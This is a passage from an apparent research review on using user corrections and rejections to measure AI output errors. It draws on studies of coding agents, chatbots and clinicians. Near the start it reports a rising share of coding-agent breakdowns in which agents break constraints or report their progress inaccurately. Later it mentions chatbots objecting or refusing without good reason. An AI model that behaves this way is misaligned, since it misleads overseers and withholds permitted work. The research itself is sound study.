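Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of breakdowns per user turn fell. The share involving broken constraints or inaccurate progress reports grew, while the share involving wrong diagnoses, overreach or faulty implementation shrank. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may favour correct code and finished tasks because these are easier to measure than following constraints and reporting honestly.

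The increase in broken constraints is better supported than the increase in inaccurate reports, because it was statistically significant in both command-line and code-editor sessions. The increase in inaccurate reports was significant only when the researchers combined the two groups. Some of the overall fall in breakdowns may reflect a move to command-line agents, since editor sessions had about 13 breakdowns per 100 turns, compared with 5 on the command line.

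One form of breakdown can become less frequent even as its share of all breakdowns grows. If breakdowns fell from 10 to 5 per 100 turns while the share involving broken constraints rose from 30% to 40%, breakdowns of that kind would fall from 3 to 2 per 100 turns. A developer tracking one form of breakdown should therefore report its rate per turn as well as its share.

### Dissatisfaction that users don't express

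An annotator can only recognise an objection that leaves a trace in the text. Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, tested how much of users' dissatisfaction shows in what they write, using 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT answers that dissatisfied them. The task was to identify the user messages that came straight after those answers. There were 147 such messages out of 824 (17.8%).

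The researchers scored each method by its precision averaged over the range of recall. Random guessing would score about 17.8% and a perfect method 100%. GPT-5.1 scored 25.9% when it saw only the user's message, and 19.9% when it also saw the answer before it. A small model trained on the data scored 33.1% from the user's message and 32.0% from ChatGPT's answer alone, so reading the user's reaction barely improved on guessing from the answer.

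Corrections are hard to recognise because a user's wording does not always match their satisfaction. One dissatisfied user asked for "10 more" ideas and then wrote "5 more", which most readers would take as a sign that the first ten were welcome. In a Japanese conversation, a user clearly corrected the model by replying "No, that's the one currently airing on terrestrial television", but did not mark the answer as dissatisfying.

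The low scores are partly due to the labelling, which counted every message after a dissatisfying answer as dissatisfied, even if the user had moved on without mentioning the problem. Tang and colleagues looked only for visible pushback, so the high precision they report is consistent with these results. Even if a model recognises stated objections well, its output may be a poor guide to how many users were unhappy.

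The useful clues also seem to differ between languages. In English, adding the user's previous message to one detection method's input raised its score by 12.8 percentage points. The same change raised the score by only 0.8 points in Polish and lowered it by 1.0 in Japanese. The Polish and Japanese samples had 20 and 26 conversations, so Saito and colleagues could not separate the effects of language and sample size. Still, developers have no good reason to assume that a classifier tested in English works equally well in other languages.

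### How to check an annotator model

The first step is to write a codebook, a set of labelling rules with examples. It should include rules for cases that the published schemes label differently, such as requests for clarification, changes of mind and new information, and for mixed messages. Liu and colleagues give the example "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which contains both praise and a request for something missing. Annotators should record which output each objection concerns, since users sometimes complain about an earlier output.

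It helps to record a user's reaction separately from whether it was deserved. The annotation scheme in *The Verification Horizon* (2026) has a field for each. If an agent follows its instructions correctly and the user objects anyway, the first field is negative and the second marks the objection as unreasonable. The first field is enough to calculate a rejection rate, and the second helps when comparing that rate with actual errors.

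Next, two people should label the same sample independently. Poor agreement is often a sign that the codebook is missing a rule. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers labelled whether 300 chatbot conversations had completed the user's task. They agreed on only 62%, with a kappa of 0.25. Most of the disagreement came from conversations with no real task, such as a user saying "Hi" and the model offering help. One more rule could have settled many of those cases. Tang and colleagues revised their categories over three rounds of labelling before using them on the full dataset.

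Once the labellers agree well enough, they can measure the model's precision and recall by checking both messages it flagged and messages it didn't. Suppose it flags 1,000 of 10,000 messages as corrections. The labellers check 200 of the flagged messages at random and find that 160 are real corrections. Precision is therefore 80%, which implies that about 800 of the 1,000 flags are right. They also check 400 random unflagged messages and find 8 corrections, or 2%, which implies about 180 missed corrections among all 9,000 unflagged messages. Recall is then 800 out of 980, or about 82%.

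In this example, the true correction rate is 9.8% of messages and the reported rate is 10%, because the 200 false alarms nearly cancel the 180 misses. The recall figure is still imprecise, because finding 8 corrections in 400 unflagged messages could mean anywhere from about 80 to 350 misses overall, or recall between roughly 70% and 91%. Checking more unflagged messages would narrow that range.

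A sample with extra flagged messages also needs weighting before it can represent ordinary traffic. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* sampled equal numbers of conversations with each of the model's three labels. The model agreed with one researcher on 52% of the sampled conversations and with the other on 39%. When the sample was weighted to match the full dataset, estimated agreement rose to 72% and 81%.

The developer should repeat these measurements for each product and language, and again whenever the annotator model or its prompt changes. A larger annotator model does not always agree better with human judgment. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) compared three versions of GPT-5.4 with human judges on a related task, deciding whether a user message written by a model was a genuine follow-up to the conversation. On a set of difficult cases, the mid-sized version agreed with the judges 87% of the time,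 the full version 77% and the smallest 67%.

When a developer changes the annotator, the old and new rejection rates are no longer comparable. To make them comparable again, the developer can run the new annotator on a sample of old messages and recalculate the earlier rate.

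## Errors that users let pass

The number of errors a rejection rate reveals depends on its sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that lead to a recorded rejection or correction. Estimates vary widely. In a large sample of chatbot conversations, users visibly reacted in about a fifth of those that went wrong. In a small experiment, programmers whose only task was to judge answers recognised about three-fifths of the wrong ones. Sensitivity is probably far lower for faults that only a specialist would find than for those that anyone can see on a screen.

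### Invisible failures in chat

Potts and Sudhof studied WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, whose users got free access in return for letting researchers publish their chats. After removing immediate refusals and conversations marked as explicit or adversarial, they randomly sampled 100,000 conversations in English. Their annotator model, Claude Opus 4.6, found a failure in 62,557 of them.

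| Kind of failure | What the user did | Conversations | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Reacted to the problem | 7,632 | 12% |
| Invisible | Gave no sign of a problem | 49,368 | 79% |
| Mixed | Reacted to some problems and not to others | 5,557 | 9% |

Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitoring system that looks for complaints and corrections would catch only 12% of failures. That figure is a little low because it leaves out mixed conversations, in which users reacted to some errors and let others pass. Including them gives 13,189 conversations, or 21%. The share of individual errors that drew a reaction may be lower than 21%, since users didn't react to every error in the mixed conversations.

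Potts and Sudhof first had models read each conversation and decide directly whether it had failed, but Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reached a kappa of only 0.62. They then split the labelling into two stages. In the first, three models tagged each turn with signals from a list of 63. Fifty describe the chatbot's behaviour, such as a factual error or an unstated assumption, and 13 describe the user's, such as a correction or a repeated request. In the second, the annotator saw only a short report of these tags, not the conversation, and decided whether there had been a failure and of what type. With this method, kappa rose to 0.84.

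The researchers sorted invisible failures into eight types, and one conversation could have several. The walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap were the most common, and each occurred more often than all visible failures combined. In the drift, the conversation strays from what the user wanted. In the contradiction unravel, the chatbot reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging it. In the death spiral, the user keeps asking or correcting and gets much the same answer each time. In a partial recovery, the conversation gets back on course after an error but doesn't fully meet the user's goal. The mystery failure covers everything else and occurred in only 10 conversations.

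A rejection count would include some of these failures, despite their name, because a user in a death spiral may object several times and a partial recovery often begins with a correction.

### How reliable the 79% figure is

In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message. There was no later message that could correct an error, so a failure in these conversations is invisible almost by definition. Among failed conversations with more than one turn, the invisible share falls to 50%, which means users reacted to at least one problem in about half of them.

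A developer who counts written corrections across all conversations will miss the failures in single-turn ones, so 79% is a fair description of what that count leaves out. It is a poor estimate of how often people fail to notice errors, because someone who spots a false claim and closes the window leaves the same transcript as someone who believes it. A product with a thumbs-down or regenerate button could record reactions to a single answer that never appear in the transcript.

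The labels are less certain than a kappa of 0.84 suggests. In the second stage, both models read the same report of tags, so their agreement mostly shows that they interpreted the tags alike. They agreed less about the tags themselves, especially those for the hidden errors on which the 79% depends. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot, but 0.49 for factual errors and 0.46 for false confidence. Potts and Sudhof read transcripts to develop the categories, but these figures compare models only with other models.

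The walkaway is especially doubtful. When two models read the conversations directly, their agreement on this type was barely better than chance (kappa 0.16). The main sign of a walkaway is that the user stops writing, but users also stop when they have what they need.

These figures are also hard to treat as estimates of sensitivity. Failures should be judged independently of the user's reaction, but the annotator saw the tags for corrections and frustration when it decided whether a conversation had failed. A complaint probably made a failure label more likely, which would overstate the share of failures that users react to. A strict annotator would understate that share if it marked failures in conversations that had served the user well enough.

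The chatbots in WildChat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, are also long out of date. Potts and Sudhof therefore had four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, answer 2,000 of the single-turn requests. The original answers had failed in 41.7% of cases, compared with under 10% for the newest models. This is evidence that models now fail less often. Most of the remaining failures were again invisible, but no user read the new answers, so the rerun provides almost no evidence about how often users react to failures. The annotator was also no more capable than some of the models it checked, so it may have missed some of their errors.

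The failure rates from the two parts of the study are hard to reconcile. If 41.7% of the single-turn conversations in the full sample had failed, about 98% of the longer ones would have had to fail for the total to reach 62,557. The failure rate probably depends a good deal on the sample or the labelling run.

### Experiments with known errors

Researchers who know in advance which outputs are wrong can measure what people miss without relying on an annotator. An early example is *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (2023), in which twelve programmers, most of them students, judged ChatGPT's answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions. The study used eight questions, and the researchers had already found that ChatGPT's answers to five of them were wrong. Participants also saw a human-written answer to each question, and they could search the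 web and run the code. They still failed to recognise the wrong ChatGPT answers 39% of the time.

Participants often missed errors when checking meant running code in a development environment or reading long documentation. Seven said that clear and insightful explanations had persuaded them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. The researchers found no significant relation between knowing a topic and catching errors in it, but with only 12 participants they could easily have missed one.

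These programmers recognised 61% of wrong answers, but sensitivity in everyday use is probably lower. The programmers were looking for errors and didn't have to decide whether to complain about them. If 70% of users who notice an error object to it, and the system records 90% of the objections, a 61% recognition rate gives a sensitivity of about 38%. However, a programmer at work tries the answer on a real problem, which may expose errors that a participant with 20 minutes for several questions would miss.

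Medical researchers have run larger experiments with planted errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically.

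Physicians given error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given flawed ones. The second figure includes three cases without planted errors. If both groups did equally well on those three, the second group was right in about 62% of the cases with errors, 29 points lower than the first group.

This doesn't directly give a sensitivity, because a physician might ignore a recommendation without noticing that it was wrong, or notice the error and still choose the wrong diagnosis. But the errors clearly changed many decisions, even though the physicians had trained to look for them.

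Warnings can help users catch errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT-5.1, and all of them received planted errors in three. Half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, beside each recommendation, a traffic light with an accuracy rating derived from three models of different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The researchers tested the two cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. If a developer added similar warnings to a product, users might reject more of its wrong outputs, which could raise the rejection rate with no change in the model.

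*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients in which physicians had the chatbot's help in some consultations but not in others. A classifier did little better than chance at telling physicians' notes from the two kinds of consultation apart. The researchers consider this compelling evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's content directly. It is weaker evidence that physicians would have caught an error, because the comparison included no planted errors. The notes could also have looked alike because the chatbot and the physicians usually agreed.

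Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 people in the United States and found high awareness that these systems make mistakes. Many respondents said they checked the output, for instance against other online sources. Users are therefore likely to catch some errors, but the physicians and programmers in the experiments let many through even though they knew errors were possible and had the means to check.

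### Vulnerabilities in committed code

The SWE-chat dataset shows some of the errors that get past users in real work. The developers in it had installed Entire, an open-source tool that logs their sessions with coding agents, links each log to the code they then committed, and records whether the human or the agent wrote each committed line. By September 2026, the dataset included 589 users and more than 700 projects, although about 16% of the sessions came from Entire's own project. Baumann and colleagues grouped the sessions by who wrote the committed code.

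| | Human wrote all of it | Human and agent shared it | Agent wrote at least 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of sessions | 25% | 34% | 41% |
| Agent's lines that reached a commit | Not applicable | 56% | 65% |
| New vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| Prompts followed by pushback | About 46% | About 46% | About 46% |

The last column shows vibe coding, which grew from under 20% of sessions in February 2026 to over 50% in recent months. The vulnerability rate for vibe coding was about 3.2 times that of shared work.

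Baumann and colleagues looked for vulnerabilities with Semgrep, a program that searches code for patterns known to be risky. They ran it on each project before and after every commit and counted the new findings in the files that had changed. This method counts only vulnerabilities that reached a commit, so the higher rate in vibe coding could mean that the agent wrote more of them, developers removed fewer, or both.

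A rough calculation suggests that the agent's larger share of the code is not the whole explanation. By per-session averages, agents wrote about 42% of the committed lines in shared work. If those lines had the vibe-coding rate of 0.47 and the other lines had the human-only rate of 0.12, shared work would have about 0.27 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines, but the actual figure is 0.15. Closer checking could account for the difference, but so could easier tasks or different kinds of project. An average per session may also differ from an average per line.

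The pushback rate would hardly have changed even if developers had objected to every extra vulnerability. Vibe coders introduce 0.47 vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines, or fewer than one per 2,000, and they already object for other reasons after almost half of their prompts. The constant 46% is therefore poor evidence that vibe coders overlook errors in general.

Labelling mistakes may also have made the three pushback rates look more alike than they were. If the annotator model was 79% accurate both on messages with pushback and on messages without it, a true difference of 10 percentage points would have appeared as about 6.

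The vulnerabilities also vary in importance. A third of the findings came from one rule about GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests and publishes code. The rule flags projects that refer to an outside script by a movable label, which the script's owner could later attach to different code. A developer would not notice this problem by running the program.

### Corrections in SWE-Together

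There is also evidence that corrections can follow errors closely. *SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared seven models on 109 coding tasks rebuilt from recorded sessions with real developers. Almost half of the tasks came from SWE-chat. The researchers started with 11,260 sessions and kept about 1%, choosing those with a clear goal, a recoverable copy of the project and a result they could check.

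A language model plays the user, because a new agent may take a different path from the original session and replaying the developer's messages word for word wouldn't work. The model's instructions describe what the original developer wanted and the circumstances in which they spoke up. After each agent turn, the simulated user reads a summary of what the agent did. It stays silent by default, but it may send a message to ask a question, redirect the agent or add a requirement.

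Another model checks the finished project against a fixed list of weighted goals. A run succeeds if the goals it meets account for at least 85% of the total weight. Wu and colleagues ran every model twice on each task.

They also calculate a correction score for each run:

correction score = corrections + 0.2 × nudges

The simulated user makes a correction when it says the work is wrong, incomplete or off track, and a nudge when it only hints at a problem, for example with a sceptical question. New requests, neutral checks and approval don't count. Two corrections and three nudges would give a score of 2.6. The score is a count per task with no upper limit, whereas a rejection rate is a share of outputs.

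| Model | Successful runs | Average correction score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 63% | 1.38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 1.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.59 |
| GLM-5.2 | 55% | 1.53 |
| GLM-5.1 | 52% | 1.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 1.76 |
| MiniMax-2.7 | 40% | 2.17 |

Across the seven models, the correlation between the correction score and the share of successful runs was −0.92, meaning that better models needed fewer corrections. The correlation was this strong even though corrections help an agent finish its task and so should raise the success rate of the models that receive more of them.

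With only seven models, the approximate 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.56 to −0.99. Much of the correlation also comes from MiniMax-2.7, and without that model it would be about −0.81. The score also misranks models in the middle of the table. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.1 succeeded less often than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 but drew slightly fewer corrections. Developers comparing two versions of one model often have to detect a difference of that size.

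The simulated user is also more attentive than most people. It reads a summary after every turn, doesn't get bored, and is given the original developer's priorities at the start. Its sensitivity is probably high and likely similar for every model. Because the design nearly fixed sensitivity and the false-rejection rate, corrections were bound to rise with errors. In ordinary use, sensitivity can differ between models, and this experiment cannot measure how often that happens.

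The success score and the corrections also partly depend on the same information. Wu and colleagues used the original session both to write the list of goals and to instruct the simulated user. If the original developer overlooked a bug, it may be missing from both the list and the instructions, which would make the two measures agree more closely than they should.

In a separate test, four people compared real sessions with simulated ones and mistook the simulated user for the real one in 46% of 312 judgements, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The simulated messages are therefore realistic, but this doesn't show that the simulated user detects the same errors as a real one. It cannot see the screen, so it has no direct way to detect visual faults, and it cannot edit files or interrupt an agent mid-turn.

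### When users notice errors

Users are more likely to catch an error if they can check the output easily. Among the ten most common subjects in Potts and Sudhof's sample, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. They suggest this is because code is easy to verify and developers are inclined to object. Creative writing was more closely associated with the silent mismatch. The high pushback rate on interface work in SWE-chat fits this explanation, because a developer can often judge an interface by looking at it.

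*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites evidence that people defer more to an algorithm when its output is harder to verify independently. According to the review, having the algorithm explain its output doesn't consistently reduce this deference and can increase trust in wrong recommendations.

Expertise also helps, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms using suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the product and made 12 of its 50 suggestions wrong.

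| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, but they still rated most of those mammograms incorrectly. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, so the wrong ones may have had a larger effect than they would with a product that people had already seen fail. The suggestions didn't come from a language model, but *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation that did use one, likewise found that radiology residents with more training were much less prone to follow the model's estimates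 uncritically. It included only 20 residents, so the size of that advantage is very uncertain.

To catch an error, a user needs expertise relevant to that kind of error. Baumann and colleagues classed more SWE-chat sessions under "expert nitpickers", who make precise technical demands, than under any other user type, and this type was also the most common in vibe coding. Such a user can be exacting about how a feature should work without knowing how an attacker might exploit it.

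How soon an error shows up probably also affects whether users correct it. If a button does nothing, the developer finds out within minutes and can tell the agent in the next message. A security vulnerability may cause no harm for months. The person who then discovers it may never have used the agent, and any repair will happen outside the logged session. Errors that show up quickly are often also easy to check, and these studies don't separate the two effects.

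A product can also prompt users to look more closely. In SWE-chat, presenting a finished plan made up only about 0.1% of the agent's actions, but it was the last action in 14.7% of the turns that users interrupted. A plan is short, and a user who rejects a bad one can prevent the mistake. Agents that show plans more often may therefore be interrupted more often, even if their plans are just as good.

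Sensitivity is an average over obvious and hidden errors, so it changes when their proportions change. In an invented example, users reject 90% of obvious errors and 10% of hidden ones, and a new version of the model makes far fewer obvious errors.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious errors | 50 | 10 |
| Hidden errors | 50 | 50 |
| Obvious errors that drew a rejection | 45 | 9 |
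| Hidden errors that drew a rejection | 5 | 5 |
| Sensitivity | 50% | 23% |

Errors fall by 40%, while rejections of wrong outputs fall by 72%. The new version is better and users are as careful as before, but measuring the improvement by rejections would greatly overstate it.

Potts and Sudhof's rerun hints at such a shift. Compared with the original answers, 95% fewer of Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were tagged as stalling the conversation, but only 37% fewer were tagged as making a silent assumption. The evidence is weak because the annotator models agreed poorly on what counted as a silent assumption. Still, a developer who measured sensitivity on an older model should measure it again for a newer one.

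## Corrections of outputs that were not wrong

Users also reject outputs that are not wrong. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, and users object to half of the wrong ones and to 5% of the rest. The developer records 50 objections to wrong outputs and 45 to outputs that were not wrong. Users are ten times as likely to object to a wrong output, yet almost half of the objections are false rejections because most outputs are right.

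### Why users object

When a request is vague, the model may pick a reasonable reading that differs from the one the user had in mind. Among breakdowns in which an agent misread the developer's intent, Tang and colleagues traced 44% to a gap in the developer's instructions. In one, the developer asked for pages and got endless scrolling. Such cases make up about 12% of all the breakdowns in their data.

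Users sometimes correct an output because they have changed their minds. Baumann and colleagues class some developers as "mind changers", who redirect the goal partway through a session, though they found this in only 4.6% of vibe-coding sessions. A user may also add a preference that the request didn't mention, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan. Users can also be mistaken, as when someone misremembers a date and tells the model that the correct one is wrong.

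Finally, the output may be correct but slow or in the wrong place. An agent might write an accurate explanation in the README when the developer wanted it in a code comment. Anthropic found that users sometimes interrupted because the work was slow or excessive, and some of that work was probably correct.

Whether these are false rejections depends on what counts as an error. Endless scrolling is acceptable if the code only has to work, but a reviewer who also considers whether it suits the developer might decide that the agent should have asked which kind of paging the developer wanted. Reviewers need to settle the standard before anyone looks at the corrections.

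### Corrections that would help everyone

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) estimated what share of users' objections would improve the answer for other people. They used one model to extract objections from real conversations in English and another, Gemini-3-Flash, to classify whether each objection was relevant to another user asking the same question. The researchers' criteria for relevance were factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and missing crucial information. They excluded matters of taste, such as "Make it shorter", and anything specific to one user's circumstances. Gemini-3-Flash classified 47.9% of the objections as relevant to everyone.

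A human annotator reviewed 165 of these decisions and judged about 142 correct and 12 incorrect. The other 11 concerned subjects too unfamiliar for the annotator to judge. Excluding those, the annotator agreed with 92% of the decisions, but had seen the model's reasoning, which may have encouraged agreement.

The other 52.1% of objections probably include some ordinary messages that the first model misclassified as objections, so they can't all be counted as false rejections. Some of the relevant objections may also have been to correct answers. The instructions had no separate label for a user who confidently "corrects" a right answer, so such an objection could have been labeled relevant if Gemini-3-Flash also judged the answer wrong.

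The same paper makes a strong case for the signal. The revisions described earlier fixed more problems when the model saw the user's complaint. They used only general objections, so they are evidence that those are useful but don't show how much a model gains from other objections.

Even a vague objection can help a model correct an error. In tests with planted errors, the smaller model fixed 49% of the problems with no feedback, 60% when told only that the answer was wrong, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when given the solution.

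Earlier researchers, including Liu and colleagues, had found that revisions made with user feedback scored worse than revisions made without it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the scoring was at fault. They took the real cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, and used Gemini-3.1-Pro, a strong annotator model, to judge which revision was better. They gave it the conversation and both revisions, but not the user's objection. It chose the revision made with feedback in only 34% of 215 cases from the larger model and 54% of 274 cases from the smaller one. They found that it tended to reward improvements in style.

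These percentages are uncertain because they also depend on an automated score to identify which revisions fixed the problem. On real conversations, that score agreed only weakly with human annotators (kappa 0.24), so some informed revisions may have fixed nothing. On the planted errors, agreement was good (kappa 0.81), but the annotator model still preferred the informed revision in only 55% of the larger model's cases, compared with 81% of the smaller model's. A developer who uses a model to judge whether users' corrections were worth following may therefore dismiss some good ones.

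### The same work for a more demanding user

The number of corrections also depends on the user. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents the same 75 tasks with two kinds of simulated user. The neutral user explained the requirements when the agent asked. The demanding user, modelled on the "expert nitpickers" in SWE-chat, began with a brief request, inspected the agent's files and revealed further requirements one at a time.

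| Agent's model | Exchanges, neutral user | Exchanges, demanding user | Tasks solved, neutral user | Tasks solved, demanding user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.7 | 7.0 | 29.3% | 25.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 29.3% | 22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 25.3% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3.3 | 6.5 | 17.3% | 14.7% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 13.3% | 14.7% |

For the first four models, the demanding user raised the number of exchanges by 90 to 97%, while the success rate fell by 3 to 7 percentage points. With 75 tasks, that is two to five tasks, which could partly be chance. Kimi K2.6 was an exception because it usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could ask for anything else.

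Many of the extra exchanges looked like corrections, but not all of them were. In one task, the agent had to make a single network connection carry several streams of data. The neutral user gave a full specification, approved the plan with one small note and then wrote "Looks good, ship it." The demanding user called the configuration "wrong" and two other parts "still off", each time supplying exact names or fields that it had apparently held back. Under Kim and colleagues' rules, information that the agent could not have had doesn't count as pushback, but an annotator model might well label it as pushback because of the word "wrong".

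Changing the model that played the demanding user had a similar effect. When GPT-5.5 played the user instead of Claude Opus 4.7, the agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had 11.8 exchanges per task instead of 6.9, and it solved 30.7% of the tasks instead of 22.7%. A developer who took more user messages as a sign of worse output would have ranked the two runs in the wrong order.

Vague requests also cause real failures. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it had all the requirements from the start, but 26.7% when the demanding users revealed them gradually. If a product's users begin to write vaguer requests, its error and false-rejection rates may both rise.

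### When the user is mistaken

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the chatbot clearly challenged something the user had said. One model labelled whether the chatbot's position was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back. Among users who replied, 19.3% pushed back when the chatbot was right (95% confidence interval 16.2 to 22.5) and 23.8% when it was wrong (17.8 to 29.7). Users pushed back on 20.5% of challenges overall. If every challenge received a label, the chatbot was right in about 70% of the cases where users pushed back.

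The labels are uncertain, though, because a second model that relabelled 150 of the challenges agreed only moderately with the first (kappa 0.52). The gap was wider with the second model's labels, at 13.8% and 26.6%. "Wrong" also covers cases where the chatbot refused a request or raised an objection without good reason, so the comparison isn't limited to factual errors.

Experiments with known answers show a similar pattern. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that was right 75% of the time. They overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants gave an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer.

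| Situation | Rejected when the AI was right | Rejected when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot challenges the user, first set of labels | 19% | 24% |
| Chatbot challenges the user, second set of labels | 14% | 27% |
| Advice on used-car prices | 28% | 39% |
| Suggestion that differs from the participant's first answer | 52% | 66% |

In each case, people were more likely to reject a wrong output than a correct one, but not by much. In the used-car experiment, 68% of the overrides went against correct advice, because correct advice was three times as common as wrong advice.

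These figures probably overstate the false-rejection rate of an ordinary product. Two of the three studies cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, and most correct answers don't contradict anyone. Huang also chose clear challenges. In a random sample of 50 challenges, only 8–10% of users pushed back.

Simulated users make fewer mistaken corrections relative to the errors they catch. When a GPT-based simulator wrote the next message in the same conversations, it pushed back on 21% of the challenges labelled correct and 49% of those labelled incorrect, a gap of 28 percentage points compared with 4.5 for real users. Experiments such as SWE-Together, in which a simulated user's corrections closely followed agents' failures, therefore call for caution, because real developers may make more mistaken corrections. However, Huang studied chat rather than coding, and other simulators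 behaved differently.

Users can make mistaken corrections by editing the work themselves. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found that 59% of SWE-chat sessions include code changes by the user. To test the effect of bad edits, they gave nine models 200 coding tasks and had a simulated user change the code while the agent was working. A separate model wrote the edits, which looked plausible and averaged seven lines. Almost all were confirmed to break the known correct solution.

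The faulty edits lowered the share of tasks solved by an average of 7.7 percentage points, with drops ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Among the runs that failed only when the user interfered, 63% ended with the user's faulty code still active, which suggests that models often accept a mistaken correction. Helpful edits hardly changed the results (−0.1 points across seven models), so the interruption itself did not cause the drop.

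The experiment shows how one mistake could be counted twice, but not how often real users make such mistakes, because Tan and colleagues planted them. The developer's bad edit is logged as a correction of work that was fine, and when the program later fails, the developer complains again. The second complaint concerns a real fault, but one the developer introduced, so anyone who traces complaints back to errors needs to check who wrote the faulty lines.

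### Clinicians who override alerts

Medicine has a longer record of checking whether people were right to reject a computer's output. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug combinations, and doctors override most warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies with override rates from 46% to 96%. In those studies, reviewers, mostly pharmacists and physicians, compared the overrides with patients' records and published guidelines, and judged between 29% and 100% of the overrides appropriate.

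The share of overrides that were appropriate varied widely by type of alert, ranging from 63% to 100% for allergy alerts and from 0% to 95% for drug interaction alerts. The lowest overall figure comes from *Understanding physicians’ behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, a study of alerts about drugs that can be risky for patients with poor kidney function. Doctors overrode 78% of the alerts, and reviewers judged 85 of the 289 overrides they examined (29%) to be appropriate.

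A doctor can appropriately override a drug interaction alert that was correct. Two drugs may interact, but the patient may have taken both before without trouble, or the doctor may plan to monitor the patient. The alert is then accurate but unnecessary, much like a correct answer to a question the user has already settled.

Most audits check only the alerts that doctors overrode. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, Park, Chae and colleagues (2022) also checked alerts that doctors in a Seoul emergency department seemed to have accepted. According to the system's log, doctors had overridden 200 of the alerts and accepted 182. Only 7% of the overridden alerts and 7.7% of the accepted ones were relevant to the patient, so the doctors' responses did not appear to indicate whether an alert was relevant.

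The log was misleading because doctors often deleted an order after an alert and then placed the same order again. When Park and colleagues counted a repeat order within 48 hours as an override, the result changed substantially.

| What the doctor finally did | Alert was relevant | Alert was not relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Overrode it | 15 | 340 |
| Followed it | 13 | 8 |

Reviewers could not decide on another six cases. Of the alerts that doctors overrode, 4% were relevant, compared with 62% of those they followed. The doctors' responses were informative, but poor records of them had hidden this. The numbers are small, and the reviewers agreed only moderately on which alerts were relevant (kappa 0.47) and less on whether the doctors' responses were appropriate (kappa 0.28).

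The percentages don't apply to language models, because doctors hadn't asked for the alerts and nearly all of them were irrelevant. Developers can still use the method by checking accepted outputs as well as rejected ones, and by checking later whether the user kept to the decision. For example, a user who undoes an agent's change and restores it five minutes later has not really rejected it.

### Sorting corrections before counting them

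A developer can remove many false rejections by sorting corrections into errors, unmet preferences, new requests and user mistakes. Sorting them requires the whole conversation up to the output, along with any standing instructions and project files, because these show what information the model had.

Reviewers should judge the output against the written standard before reading the user's objection, so that their judgement is independent. They should then check every fault the user mentions, because users often know things that a reviewer would miss. If the user has pointed out a real failure to meet the standard, the correction counts as an output error.

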